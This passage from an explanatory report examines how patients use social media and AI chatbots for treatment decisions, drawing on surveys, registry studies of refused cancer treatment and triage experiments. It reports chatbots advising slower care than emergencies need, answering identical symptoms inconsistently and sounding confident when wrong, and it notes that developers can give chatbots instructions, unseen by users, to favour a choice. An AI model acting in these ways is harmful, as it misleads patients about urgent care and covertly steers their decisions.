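Among people who used social media for health, 36% said a major reason was to learn from others with the same condition or similar experiences, and 35% said a major reason was to get immediate information or support. For 17%, a major reason was that they had no regular doctor or could not afford to see one. This share rose to about a third among uninsured users, who might not have seen a doctor even without social media.

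Only 36% of users said that they checked what they found with a doctor or other health professional every time or most of the time, while 31% did so some of the time and 32% rarely or never, according to detailed results from KFF. Checking matters more for a cancer drug than for a stretching exercise, but the poll did not separate the two. It is more worrying that 61% of all adults were confident that they could tell true from false health information on social media, since people who feel sure of this have little reason to ask anyone.

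### When promotion reaches the prescription pad

On 9 January 2025, the actor Mel Gibson told the podcaster Joe Rogan that three of his friends had recovered from advanced cancer after taking fenbendazole and ivermectin, a drug for parasites in people and animals. More than 60 million people watched the podcast across platforms. Both drugs have shown some effect on cancer cells in laboratories and in mice, but Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, found no adequate evidence that they work against cancer in people.

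Rockwell, Kahn and colleagues, in *Ivermectin-Benzimidazole Prescribing Following Celebrity Endorsement* (2026), checked the records of 68 million American patients for same-day prescriptions of ivermectin and a drug from fenbendazole's family. Between January and July 2025, doctors prescribed the combination about twice as often overall, and 2.6 times as often to people with cancer, as in the same months of 2024. The increase was largest among men, white patients and people in the South, which matched the audience of the podcast that carried the endorsement. Prescribing did not increase in the Northeast. The podcast is therefore a likely cause, although other publicity about the drugs could have contributed.

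These prescriptions remained rare, peaking at no more than about 7 a month for every 100,000 patients. The records leave out people who bought the drugs without a prescription, such as from farm suppliers, and do not show whether patients took them instead of cancer treatment or alongside it. In OPB's *Ivermectin is making a post-pandemic comeback, among cancer patients* (2026), an oncologist named Mizrahi said that the podcast and growing mistrust of medicine had convinced some patients to reject his advice. One young man with advanced cancer turned down chemotherapy for the two drugs. The drugs themselves can also injure the liver. *Drug-Induced Liver Injury Following Co-ingestion of Veterinary Fenbendazole and Ivermectin* describes this in a patient who had taken them for prostate cancer.

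Celebrities can also encourage people to get care that works. Screening for bowel cancer rose by 20% nationwide after the American television presenter Katie Couric had a colonoscopy on air in 2000, according to CIDRAP's *Cancer patients seek unproven antiparasitic treatments after actor's podcast appearance*. Couric's story probably persuaded people in much the same way as Gibson's, but good evidence supported colonoscopy.

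### Survival after refusing cancer treatment

Refusing effective treatment can be fatal. Johnson and colleagues (2018) used a large American cancer registry to find 281 people who had chosen alternative medicine instead of conventional treatment for breast, lung, bowel or prostate cancer that had not spread to distant parts of the body. They matched nearly all of them with two similar people each who had conventional treatment. Over about five years, the death rate was 2.5 times as high in the alternative medicine group. It was 5.7 times as high for breast cancer, 4.6 times for bowel cancer and 2.2 times for lung cancer.

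Men with prostate cancer who chose alternative medicine did not die sooner during the study. The National Cancer Institute's *Forgoing Conventional Cancer Treatments for Alternative Medicine Increases Risk of Death* explains that many men with early prostate cancer live for a long time without immediate treatment. The disease therefore produces many misleading stories. A man like Ray could refuse surgery, take a herbal supplement and truthfully tell a forum ten years later that he was perfectly well, even though the supplement had done nothing.

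*Use of Complementary and Alternative Medicine in the Management of Breast Cancer* (Ayoade, Caturegli and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of the same registry, found a similar pattern among 2.16 million women with breast cancer. Five years after diagnosis, 85% of those who had only conventional treatment were alive, compared with 60% of the 273 who had only alternative medicine and 48% of those who had no treatment. After adjustment for age, stage and other differences, alternative medicine alone was about as dangerous as no treatment.

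The size of the difference is uncertain. In *When “CAM” is not CAM*, Jeitler and Cramer (2026) point out that the cancer's stage was missing for more than a third of the women, and that the analysis apparently did not adjust for the biological type of the tumour. The registry also counts only alternative treatment that hospital staff recorded. It provides little information about the many patients who use acupuncture or massage alongside standard care. But Jeitler and Cramer agree that replacing standard treatment is a legitimate concern. Confounding would have to be very strong to explain a fivefold difference in deaths from curable breast cancer.

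These findings don't show what persuaded the patients, because the registry does not record whether they had watched a video, listened to a relative, feared chemotherapy or lacked the money for it. Some would have refused treatment even without the internet. The research estimates the danger of refusing treatment, but cannot show how many deaths online promotion causes. When a related study came out, Cary Gross, who worked on the 2018 study, told Yale Cancer Center that researchers needed to better understand the sources of misinformation. They could start by asking patients who refuse treatment what they had read and whom they had talked to.

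### Finding specialists, trials and support

Patients also use the internet to find better care. In Cologne, 37% of the women who searched online had looked for cancer specialists, and just over half of those asked had discussed something they found with their doctor. In Houston, 19% of internet users said online information had at least somewhat influenced them to join a trial. Other patients were a source of information about cancer and trials for 36% of these internet users, though George and colleagues did not ask whether they had met those patients online. Someone with a rare cancer may hear about a hospital that treats it soonest from another patient.

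Patient communities offer companionship as well as information. Bekker and colleagues cite research in which other people's experiences helped patients understand their illness, cope with treatment and navigate the health system. Patients can rarely get this support from a doctor in the middle of the night, and may not be able to get it from relatives who have never had the disease.

The evidence for these benefits is mostly patients' own reports, and it does not show that they live longer or choose better as a result. The registries used as evidence of harm count deaths but cannot connect them to anything the patients read. It is therefore impossible to say whether online advice does more good than harm overall, and the answer probably depends on the disease. A false cure is most dangerous to someone with a curable cancer who is about to start treatment. A patient who has run out of standard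 options has less to lose from searching and may find a clinical trial.

Ray has good reason to read his forum, but he would learn more by asking questions than by following the longest threads. He could ask men who have been under monitoring for five years how often they worry, what the biopsies are like and which hospitals offer good scans. Men who are doing well are more likely to answer a direct question than to start a thread. He should use the figures from the studies for the chance that his cancer will spread.

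## Who asks chatbots about treatment and what they do with the answers

A chatbot answers within seconds, while a reply on an online forum may take a day. About a third of American adults now use chatbots for health questions, and about one in five use them to learn about treatments. Most also see a doctor, so the chatbot's answer usually adds to other people's advice. For some patients, though, it replaces advice they would otherwise have sought from someone else.

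### How many people ask

In June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked American adults whether they ever used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and 51% said yes. Pew then asked these users about eight health-related reasons for using one. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of all adults used chatbots for at least one of these reasons. *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 44% of chatbot users, or about 22% of all adults, used them to get information about treatments.

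KFF polled Americans on the same subject twice in 2026. West Health, a health charity, ran a survey with the polling company Gallup in late 2025 and described it in *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026). King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) covers Britain.

| Survey | Date | Adults | What it counted | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever "use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following health and medical reasons" (any of eight) | 34% |
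| Same survey | | | Ever use them for information about treatments | 22% |
| KFF | February to March 2026 | 1,343 | Sought physical or mental health advice from AI in the past year | 32% |
| Same survey | | | Used AI to understand and compare treatments for physical health | 19% |
| KFF | May 2026 | 2,480 | Use AI "to find health information and advice" at least monthly | 29% |
| West Health | October to December 2025 | 5,660 | Used AI for health information or advice, apparently in the past 30 days | 25% |
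| King's College London (UK) | March 2026 | 2,093 | Have used a chatbot for health advice in addition to a GP or other NHS service | 25% |
| Same survey | | | Have used one instead of a GP or other NHS service | 15% |

The American totals differ partly because the surveys cover different periods. Pew asked about any use, KFF's first poll about the past year, and West Health apparently about a single month. The gap between 34% and 32% is small enough to be due to chance.

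The surveys also define AI differently. Pew asked only about chatbots and skipped the health questions for people who said they didn't use one. West Health and Gallup asked about any AI tool. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 55% of recent users in that survey had used AI built into web searches, such as the summaries above Google's results. Many people read these summaries without thinking of it as using AI, so the number of AI users a survey finds depends on which examples it mentions.

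West Health's 25% is the hardest figure to interpret. Its release gives no time period, but an Associated Press report carried by PBS (2026) says the figure covers the past 30 days. West Health equates the 25% with about 66 million people and says that 14% of recent users, or about 14 million people, skipped a visit to a doctor because of what they had read. But 14% of 66 million is only about 9 million. The 14 million figure would be right only if about 100 million adults, or nearly 40% of adults, had used AI for health in the past month.

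Gallup's questions about particular topics also suggest that recent users make up about 40% of adults. The West Health-Gallup Center website reports that 23% of all respondents had asked AI about physical symptoms in the past 30 days, while West Health puts the share among recent users at 58%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 40%, if both come from the same survey. People may forget that they used AI until they see a list of topics. The 25% figure may therefore be too low, and the number of people who skipped a visit is uncertain.

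The share of Americans who use AI for health at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026, according to KFF. Kikuchi and colleagues found that people who use chatbots for health are more likely to be under 50, to have a degree and to have a high income. Older people face most decisions about cancer or worn joints, but they use chatbots less. None of these surveys reported separate results for people choosing a treatment, so the share of patients like Ray who use chatbots could be well above the average.

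Information from poorer countries is scarcer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Health's share of conversations ranged from 5% in Pakistan to 12% in Brazil. Between 12% and 16% of the health conversations were about a particular condition and its care, the category closest to treatment decisions. These are shares of conversations, so they can't be compared with the survey figures. The researchers also paid online workers for their histories, so the group is unrepresentative. But the histories record what people typed, which a survey cannot do.

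### Why they ask

Health users in the American and British surveys most often said they used chatbots for speed or convenience. The table shows the share who gave each reason.

| Reason | West Health (US) | KFF (US) | King's College London (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed or convenience | 71% | 65% | 46% |
| Privacy or embarrassment | 18% | 36% | 25% |
| Could not afford a doctor | 14% | 19% | 11% (private care too expensive) |
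| No doctor available, or too long a wait | 16% | 18% | 25% |
| Had felt dismissed or ignored by a doctor | 21% | no figure | no figure |

The columns are not directly comparable because West Health let respondents give any number of reasons, KFF counted only major ones, and King's College London asked for each person's top three.

Cost is a reason for using chatbots mainly among people with low incomes. In the West Health survey, 32% of recent users with household incomes under $24,000 had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of $180,000 or more. KFF found a similar gap by age, with 38% of people under 30 who used AI for health information giving the lack of a regular doctor or an available appointment as a major reason, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. In Britain, where seeing a GP is free, waiting times were a more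 common reason than cost.

Patients who have felt dismissed by a doctor may not expect anyone to listen even if they can get an appointment, so more appointments would not necessarily help them. The survey recorded only how these patients felt, so it cannot show how many of the doctors had missed something.

Some of the reasons people give for asking chatbots about their health suggest that chatbots take the place of relatives and friends as well as doctors. In Britain, 14% of health users said one of their top reasons was discomfort about talking to friends or family, and 10% said it was discomfort about talking to a professional. In addition, 39% had not been sure whether their problem was serious enough for a GP. People often take that question to someone they know, like the woman in Kolkata whose neighbour told her to see a doctor immediately.

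Some people also turn to chatbots while they are already receiving medical care. KFF reports that 28% of people who used chatbots for health information said a major reason was that they had received test results before they could discuss them with a doctor.

### Seeing a doctor afterwards

In the KFF poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health in the past year later followed up with a doctor or other health professional, but only 42% of those who had asked about their mental health followed up with a mental health professional. Young adults were the least likely to follow up. About 21% of all Americans aged 18 to 29 had asked AI about their physical health and then not seen a doctor about it, roughly twice the share among older adults.

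In the West Health survey, 84% of recent users still saw a health professional, while 14% skipped a visit they would otherwise have made. The 14% figure is the better measure of how often AI replaces a visit. KFF's poll counts someone who asks about a sore ankle and stays home as having no follow-up, even if they never intended to see a doctor. However, the 14% figure relies on people's guesses about what they would have done without AI.

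In the British survey, 21% of health users had at some point decided not to seek professional advice because of a chatbot's answer, while 76% had received an answer that encouraged them to seek it. King's College London points out that some who stayed away had problems too minor to need a doctor, while others may have delayed a diagnosis. The survey does not distinguish between these two groups.

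In an experiment reported in *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a hospital in Sichuan, China, randomly offered a medical chatbot to half of the patients who booked online with certain doctors. Patients who received the offer were no more likely to miss their appointments than those who did not. This is reassuring about patients who have already booked, but it provides little evidence about people who ask a chatbot whether to book at all.

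### Checking the answer

There is little evidence on how often people check a chatbot's answer against another source. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for health information, 12 (19%) had checked what they read and 30 (48%) had followed the advice. Because the survey included so few chatbot users, the true share who check could plausibly be between 11% and 30%.

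Both figures were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. The lower rate of checking is less worrying because these users also followed the advice less often. They may have asked out of curiosity, or discounted the answer without looking further. The survey is also dated, because chatbots have improved and gained many more users since it appeared in March 2025.

People often use health information from AI without fully trusting it. In a Gallup survey reported by Raynes and Maese, a third of recent users trusted its accuracy, a third distrusted it and the rest were neutral. Only 4% trusted it strongly. KFF found much higher trust, with 69% of those who had used AI for physical health trusting it at least "a fair amount". The gap may come from the answer choices, because users with mixed views could choose a neutral answer in Gallup's survey.

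### How patients combine a chatbot with their doctors

*More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 patients in China for four weeks, with conditions ranging from kidney stones to thyroid cancer. Each patient kept a diary of what they asked chatbots, what their doctors said and what they did when the two disagreed. The researchers interviewed them at the end.

Many used a chatbot to prepare for an appointment. One woman with a dental problem arrived with three questions based on a chatbot's suggestions, about the material for her crown, chewing after the procedure and discolouration. Eighteen of the 25 patients said chatbots had helped them describe their symptoms. Such help matters in large Chinese hospitals, where a consultation may last only a few minutes.

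Preparation can also change what a patient tells the doctor. A woman with ear trouble read a chatbot's list of typical symptoms of a middle ear infection and began to suspect she had one. She told her doctor, who asked whether she was sure she had heard a popping sound. She said yes, and he examined her again and confirmed the infection. The list helped here, but a list of the wrong symptoms could lead a patient to emphasise the wrong things, which Cao and colleagues warn could mislead the doctor.

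After an appointment, patients used chatbots for a second opinion. They felt more confident about following the doctor's advice if the chatbot's answer matched it; otherwise, they compared the two and sometimes challenged the doctor. One woman's doctor recommended red-light and ozone therapy for vaginitis. The chatbot's answer supported one seven-day round but included a warning that more could damage the tissue. She decided to have one round and ask for medication if the doctor suggested another, and her doctor agreed that this would work.

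A chatbot's second opinion is more limited than a doctor's because a chatbot cannot re-examine Ray's biopsy. If it has only his description of the report, its answer will depend on the reported grade being correct. It can check whether monitoring suits a low-risk cancer, but not whether his cancer is low-risk. Some patients asked several chatbots and compared the answers, but if the original report were wrong, all the chatbots' answers would be based on the same mistake.

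Some patients also wanted time to consult a chatbot before deciding on treatment. A doctor told a woman with an abnormal thickening of the womb lining that she had to schedule surgery that day or lose the bed. She wanted to discuss it with a chatbot and her family first, and said the initiative was in her own hands. Having that option made her freer to refuse, but the doctor is better placed to judge whether such a delay is safe, since that depends on the illness.

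Patients also used chatbots to decide whether to go back to the doctor. A woman recovering from surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb, asked about her symptoms every day. The answers helped her tell normal recovery from signs that she needed care. Another patient had put off a gynaecological examination because she feared that doctors would think she had been reckless. She felt encouraged after using a chatbot and went. But Cao and colleagues warn that a calm, detailed answer could reassure someone who needs urgent treatment.

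The diaries are better evidence of what patients can do with a chatbot than of how often they do it. The 25 patients had an average age of 25, all but four were women, nearly all had a degree, and all had used chatbots before. The researchers paid them $1.50 for each entry about a consultation with a chatbot or a doctor but nothing for a day without one, which may have encouraged them to consult more often. The diaries also covered only four weeks, while Ray might be monitored for years. In China, where few patients have a family doctor, they may ask a chatbot small questions that a GP or nurse would answer elsewhere.

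### Asking on behalf of a relative

Relatives who look up symptoms and book appointments for a patient can now also ask a chatbot. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted ChatGPT conversations by whose health they concerned and found that 46% to 64% were about the user's own, depending on the country. Conversations about a dependent were much less common, and in three of the four countries women had them far more often than men.

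| Country | Women's health conversations about a dependent | Men's health conversations about a dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 11% | 1% |
| Pakistan | 9% | 4% |
| Brazil | 6% | 1% |
| India | 3% | 3% |

In Nigeria and Pakistan these conversations were most common among people aged 26 to 35, so many of the users were probably mothers asking about young children. The figures therefore provide little evidence about adults who ask about a partner or an elderly parent. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also cite a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which about one in seven concerned someone the user cared for.

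A relative who asks a chatbot about a patient's treatment may not know the patient's symptoms or wishes. If Ray's wife asks what a man with prostate cancer should do, she may leave out how much he dreads incontinence. She may also pass the answer on to him as her own opinion, and then he will not know it came from a chatbot.

### How doctors respond

Doctors called the King's College London findings on patients who use a chatbot instead of seeing a doctor "highly concerning", according to Health Tech World's *‘Highly concerning’ poll reveals one in seven preferring AI* (2026). The best evidence about patients who instead bring a chatbot's answer to the appointment comes from the Sichuan experiment.

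The hospital first divided 179 doctors at random into two groups. Only one group's patients could be offered the chatbot, and the researchers told none of the doctors about the experiment until it was over. After a month, 171 doctors filled in a questionnaire about their patients. The doctors whose patients could be offered the chatbot gave better reports on most points. Of these doctors, 25% said patients described their symptoms very clearly, compared with 19% of the other doctors, and 37% said communication went very smoothly, compared with 31%. But they thought their patients were less likely to follow medical advice.

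These differences are weak evidence. The gap between 25% and 19% is about six doctors. Patients had used the chatbot before fewer than one in ten visits to these doctors, so any effect on the doctors' view of patients in general is surprising. Chen and colleagues call the results of this questionnaire exploratory.

Access to the chatbot changed prescribing and testing mainly among doctors who had said they valued what patients learned elsewhere. It had much less effect among those who thought patients should strictly follow their doctor's advice. Whether a patient's good question changes their treatment may therefore depend on which doctor they see.

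Doctors can respond to a chatbot's answer only if they know about it. In Sichuan, 81% of the surveyed patients who had used the chatbot said they had told their doctor. The hospital had sent them the link, which probably made the chatbot easier to mention than a private conversation with ChatGPT.

### Whether chatbots weaken trust in doctors

Patients in Sichuan rated the consultations less favourably than their doctors did. Among those offered the chatbot, 83% were very satisfied with the visit, compared with about 86% of other patients. In the chatbot group, 84.5% intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% of the others. Neither question measured trust directly, although patients who trust a doctor less will probably be less willing to follow advice.

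The drop in intended compliance probably overstates the chatbot's effect. Only 17% of the patients who were offered the chatbot used it. If the same was true of those who answered the survey, the 5.5-point drop would mean that the chatbot made about a third of its users stop intending to follow all of their doctor's advice. Because only 13% of patients responded, it is more likely that users were keener to answer or that the groups differed in some other way. Hospital records also show that patients offered the chatbot were as likely as others to buy the prescribed drugs and complete the tests.

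Using a chatbot could plausibly make a consultation less satisfying. A patient who has read a long explanation at home may expect the same from a doctor who has only nine minutes. Doctors may also be less polite to patients who seem to know a lot. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier Chinese study in which doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics to actors who displayed medical knowledge while playing patients, but treated them less courteously.

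So far, most people do not seem ready to trust a chatbot over a doctor. King's College London asked what should happen if an AI approved by the NHS disagreed with a doctor's diagnosis. Of those surveyed, 55% wanted a second doctor to review the case, and only 7% would follow the AI. In the Chinese diaries, patients sometimes trusted a doctor more when a chatbot supported the doctor's advice. The effect of chatbots on trust in doctors probably depends on how often the two agree and how the doctor reacts when they do not.

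### Better-informed patients or a lack of care?

The growth in chatbot use may mean that patients are becoming better informed. In the West Health survey, 59% of recent users had used AI because they liked to do their own research before seeing a doctor, and 56% because they liked to do it afterwards. 46% said that AI had made them more confident in talking to a health professional. These people are using chatbots as well as seeing doctors, and the doctors' reports from Sichuan suggest that some patients who do this arrive better prepared. But patients who feel better informed may not choose better, so experiments have to test separately whether they do.

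The same growth may also mean that people cannot get care. In Research Live's *Seventh of the public using AI for health advice*, Amy Clark of King's College London said that people were turning to chatbots instead of their GP because chatbots were convenient and NHS capacity was stretched. The cost figures for poor Americans support this view. Surveys may understate the problem, because someone who cannot get an appointment for three weeks might say they used a chatbot because they wanted a quick answer. In the West Health survey, 42% of recent users wanted help outside normal business hours.

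Lack of access to care cannot explain most of the growth, though, and the general spread of chatbots is a simpler explanation. If lack of access were the main cause, poorer people should use chatbots for health more than richer people, but Pew found the opposite. Access to doctors is also unlikely to have worsened enough in two years to account for the rise in monthly use from 17% to 29%. Each explanation is probably right for some people, and lack of access matters most for those who are young, poor or without a regular doctor.

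Some people who have a doctor still prefer to ask a chatbot. Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Texas who takes weight-loss injections, told the Associated Press that she asks ChatGPT about symptoms instead of calling her doctor. Cheaper or faster appointments might bring back patients who skipped a visit because of cost or delay, but would probably make little difference to her.

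## How a chatbot's answer changes what people decide

A chatbot can improve a patient's decision only if the patient tells it the facts that matter, the reply is correct and fits the patient's situation, and the patient understands the reply, trusts it to the right degree and acts on it. For example, Ray could forget to mention that his cancer is the lowest grade, or receive an accurate reply that leaves out incontinence. He could also receive an excellent reply, remember only the sentence about cancer spreading, and book the operation.

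### An experiment with 1,298 people

The most informative test of these steps took place in Britain. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults to imagine being at home with an illness described in a written scenario. Each participant worked on one or two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose a level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind that choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, and four other doctors had listed the conditions that a patient in each scenario should consider.

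The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot or a control group. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o (340 people), Meta's Llama 3 (343 people) or Cohere's Command R+ (314 people), which searches the web before it answers. The 301 people in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or the NHS website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models to see how well they did without a person in between.

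| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using the models did much worse than the models alone. In every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of the final answers named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right level of care. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Those odds imply that fewer than half of the control group's answers named one, so searching the web did not work well either. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

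The chatbots lacked some information when they replied. Chatbots that could name a relevant condition more than 90% of the time did so in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of their conversations. Roughly half of the people whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition then left it out of their answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions people put in their answers, 39% were relevant, so people did barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

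Tests without real people did not predict these problems. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

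The experiment covered working out what is wrong and where to go for help, steps that usually come before a treatment decision. Ray already has a diagnosis and can copy out his biopsy report, so he is less likely to leave out a vital medical fact. But he also needs to tell the chatbot what he values, which the invented patients in the scenarios did not have to do.

### What the patient leaves out

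Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message left out necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot was likely to discuss. Patients often don't know which symptoms are important, so doctors learn to ask about them.

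Chatbot replies can also include questions about the user's situation. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Google's Gemini to reply with such questions. They had 130 Americans discuss their own health questions with both this version and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. A specific question appeared in 88% of the new version's first replies, compared with 8% of the ordinary version's. Participants found the new version more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use in future.

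How a chatbot presents its questions also affects whether people answer them. In an earlier round of the same project, only 1 of 10 people directly answered the chatbot's questions, partly because the questions were buried in long replies. One man took them for "rhetorical questions". The final version put its questions in a column separate from the answer, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the questions from that of the layout. Sayres and colleagues, who work for Google, measured satisfaction but did not check whether the answers were more accurate or led to better decisions.

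Another approach is to teach patients how to use the chatbot. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces, all of whom consulted a chatbot. Half first watched videos of up to 30 seconds on topics such as how to start and steer the conversation. This group wrote and received more text, and their conversations showed more awareness of their health needs, with an average score of 2.95 compared with 2.34 for the others. People over 40 gained the most. The trial had no group without a chatbot and did not track what people did afterwards.

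### What the chatbot replies

Even when patients give the right facts, a chatbot's reply can be wrong or inconsistent. In the British experiment, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the chatbot recommended calling the Australian emergency number.

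These models date from 2024 and are several generations older than the ones patients use now. Newer models have more knowledge, but tests of how well they judge urgency have had mixed results. Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service within ChatGPT, on written cases. The service gave the right advice in 93% of routine cases and 77% of urgent ones, but in only 48% of emergencies. In the rest of the emergencies, it recommended slower care than the patient needed. It also often suggested unnecessary care for non-urgent problems.

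OpenAI said that the test did not reflect how people typically use the product, which it designed for follow-up questions, according to a news briefing by Advisory Board (2026), a healthcare research firm. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly supports this objection. It tested six models, including GPT-5.3, on 17 scenarios and found that the failures depended partly on whether the questions resembled an exam or a patient's message. But people in the British experiment could ask follow-up questions and still did badly.

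Nobody seems to have published a repeat of that experiment with 2026 models. The nearest equivalent is a Chinese trial that compared people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine. Its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025, but the results do not appear to be public yet.

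There is also a more basic reason why a fluent reply may not contain the best choice for the patient. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, describes choosing a treatment as a problem of maximising expected utility. For each treatment, one would calculate:

> expected utility = sum of (probability of each outcome × its value to the patient)

Developers train a chatbot first to imitate text, and then to produce replies that score well as conversation. Neither stage rewards it for making a patient healthier, so it isn't trained to find the best treatment, which is the one with the highest total benefit. Weisenthal gives the example of a medical community whose doctors prescribe statins based only on cholesterol. A model that imitated them would do the same, whether or not this prevented heart attacks.

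Imitating text is still useful when its writers relied on good evidence, as the writers of clinical guidelines usually do. A chatbot can therefore give Ray reasonable estimates of how often monitored cancers spread. But its training data doesn't include how much he values avoiding incontinence, so he has to tell it, or it will answer as if he were like other men.

### Why people find the answers convincing

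Chatbot answers are easy to understand. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors answer them. Four doctors judged how accurate GPT-3's answers were. About 100 members of the public then rated a mixture of answers from HealthTap doctors and GPT-3 without knowing who had written them.

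| Average rating by the public | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Easy to understand (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The less accurate AI answers did about as well as the doctors' answers, and people found them clearly easier to understand. In a separate test, people correctly guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer only about half the time. The doctors' answers were about the same length as the AI's on average, but some were hurried and full of typing errors, which made them a weak comparison. The less accurate group also included answers that most of the judges rated "maybe" accurate, so trusting one was not always a mistake.

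A chatbot's confident tone probably also makes people more likely to follow its answer. One participant in the British experiment justified a choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident". Confidence is useful information when it comes from a doctor who hesitates when unsure, but a chatbot can give a wrong answer in the same tone as a right one.

Chatbots can also answer more questions than most doctors have time for. In a Chinese vaccination trial, parents typically asked a chatbot 12 questions, and one asked 139. Having every objection answered may convince a patient more than reading the same facts in a leaflet, although a comparison with leaflets, described below, did not find this.

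A chatbot's apparent empathy may matter less than people assume. In another vaccination trial, researchers made one version of their chatbot friendly and conversational because earlier work had linked that style to greater trust. That version changed parents' intentions no more than the ordinary one did, and possibly less.

A chatbot may also seem neutral, because it has no operation to sell and will not be hurt if the patient disagrees. Ray could reasonably find this a relief after talking to his wife and brother. But developers can instruct a chatbot to favour a particular choice, as the researchers in that vaccination trial did, and users normally cannot see those instructions. There is little direct evidence on how much seeming neutral adds to a chatbot's influence.

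### Wrong advice and labels

Patients have few ways to check a chatbot's advice. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on self-diagnosis with AI, notes that people without medical training cannot easily weigh possible diagnoses against each other or judge how reliable an answer is in their case. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors saw clear differences in quality between the medical answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten members of the public rated all three favourably. The groups were tiny, but the result fits the British experiment, in which people could hardly tell relevant suggestions from irrelevant ones.

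Medical training does not fully protect people from a model's wrong answers either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 questions about skin conditions with a model's help. They did not know that the researchers had included some wrong answers in that help. The help made the doctors more accurate overall but also led them to rely on false information.

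Access to AI advice may also make people less willing to admit that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments, not specifically medical, in which people could consult an AI whose advice was usually wrong. When accuracy wasn't rewarded, access to the AI made people much more confident and much less accurate, and they abandoned some answers they would otherwise have got right. They relied on the AI less when accuracy was rewarded. Patients have a strong incentive to be right about their own treatment, so they may be more careful too. But patients often see a doctor because they don't know something, so unwarranted confidence may keep some of them from going.

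The experiments on labels suggest that people like an AI's answers more than the idea of following an AI. Shekar and colleagues told another 100 people that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels mostly made little difference, but people trusted accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* describes experiments in which people were less inclined to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's.

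Blind ratings therefore probably exaggerate how much chatbots influence people who know they are using one. When a relative passes on a chatbot's answer as their own opinion, the patient has no reason to trust it less for coming from a chatbot. Some of the patients whose diaries Cao and colleagues collected followed a chatbot's advice even though they knew its source. One woman asked two chatbots about her symptoms and promptly went for an examination after both recommended having one immediately.

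### Accurate information in misleading words

A reply can be accurate and still lead to a worse decision. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, call this rhetorical misalignment, and define it by comparing what a person chooses after reading a reply with what a perfectly rational person would choose from the same information:

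> loss = expected result of the rational choice − expected result of the actual choice

Suppose a drug helps 70 of every 100 patients and harms the other 30. If each benefit counts as 10 points and each harm as minus 10, taking the drug is worth 4 points on average, and refusing it is worth 0. If an accurate but alarming description of the harms leads half of the patients to refuse, the average across all patients falls to 2 points.

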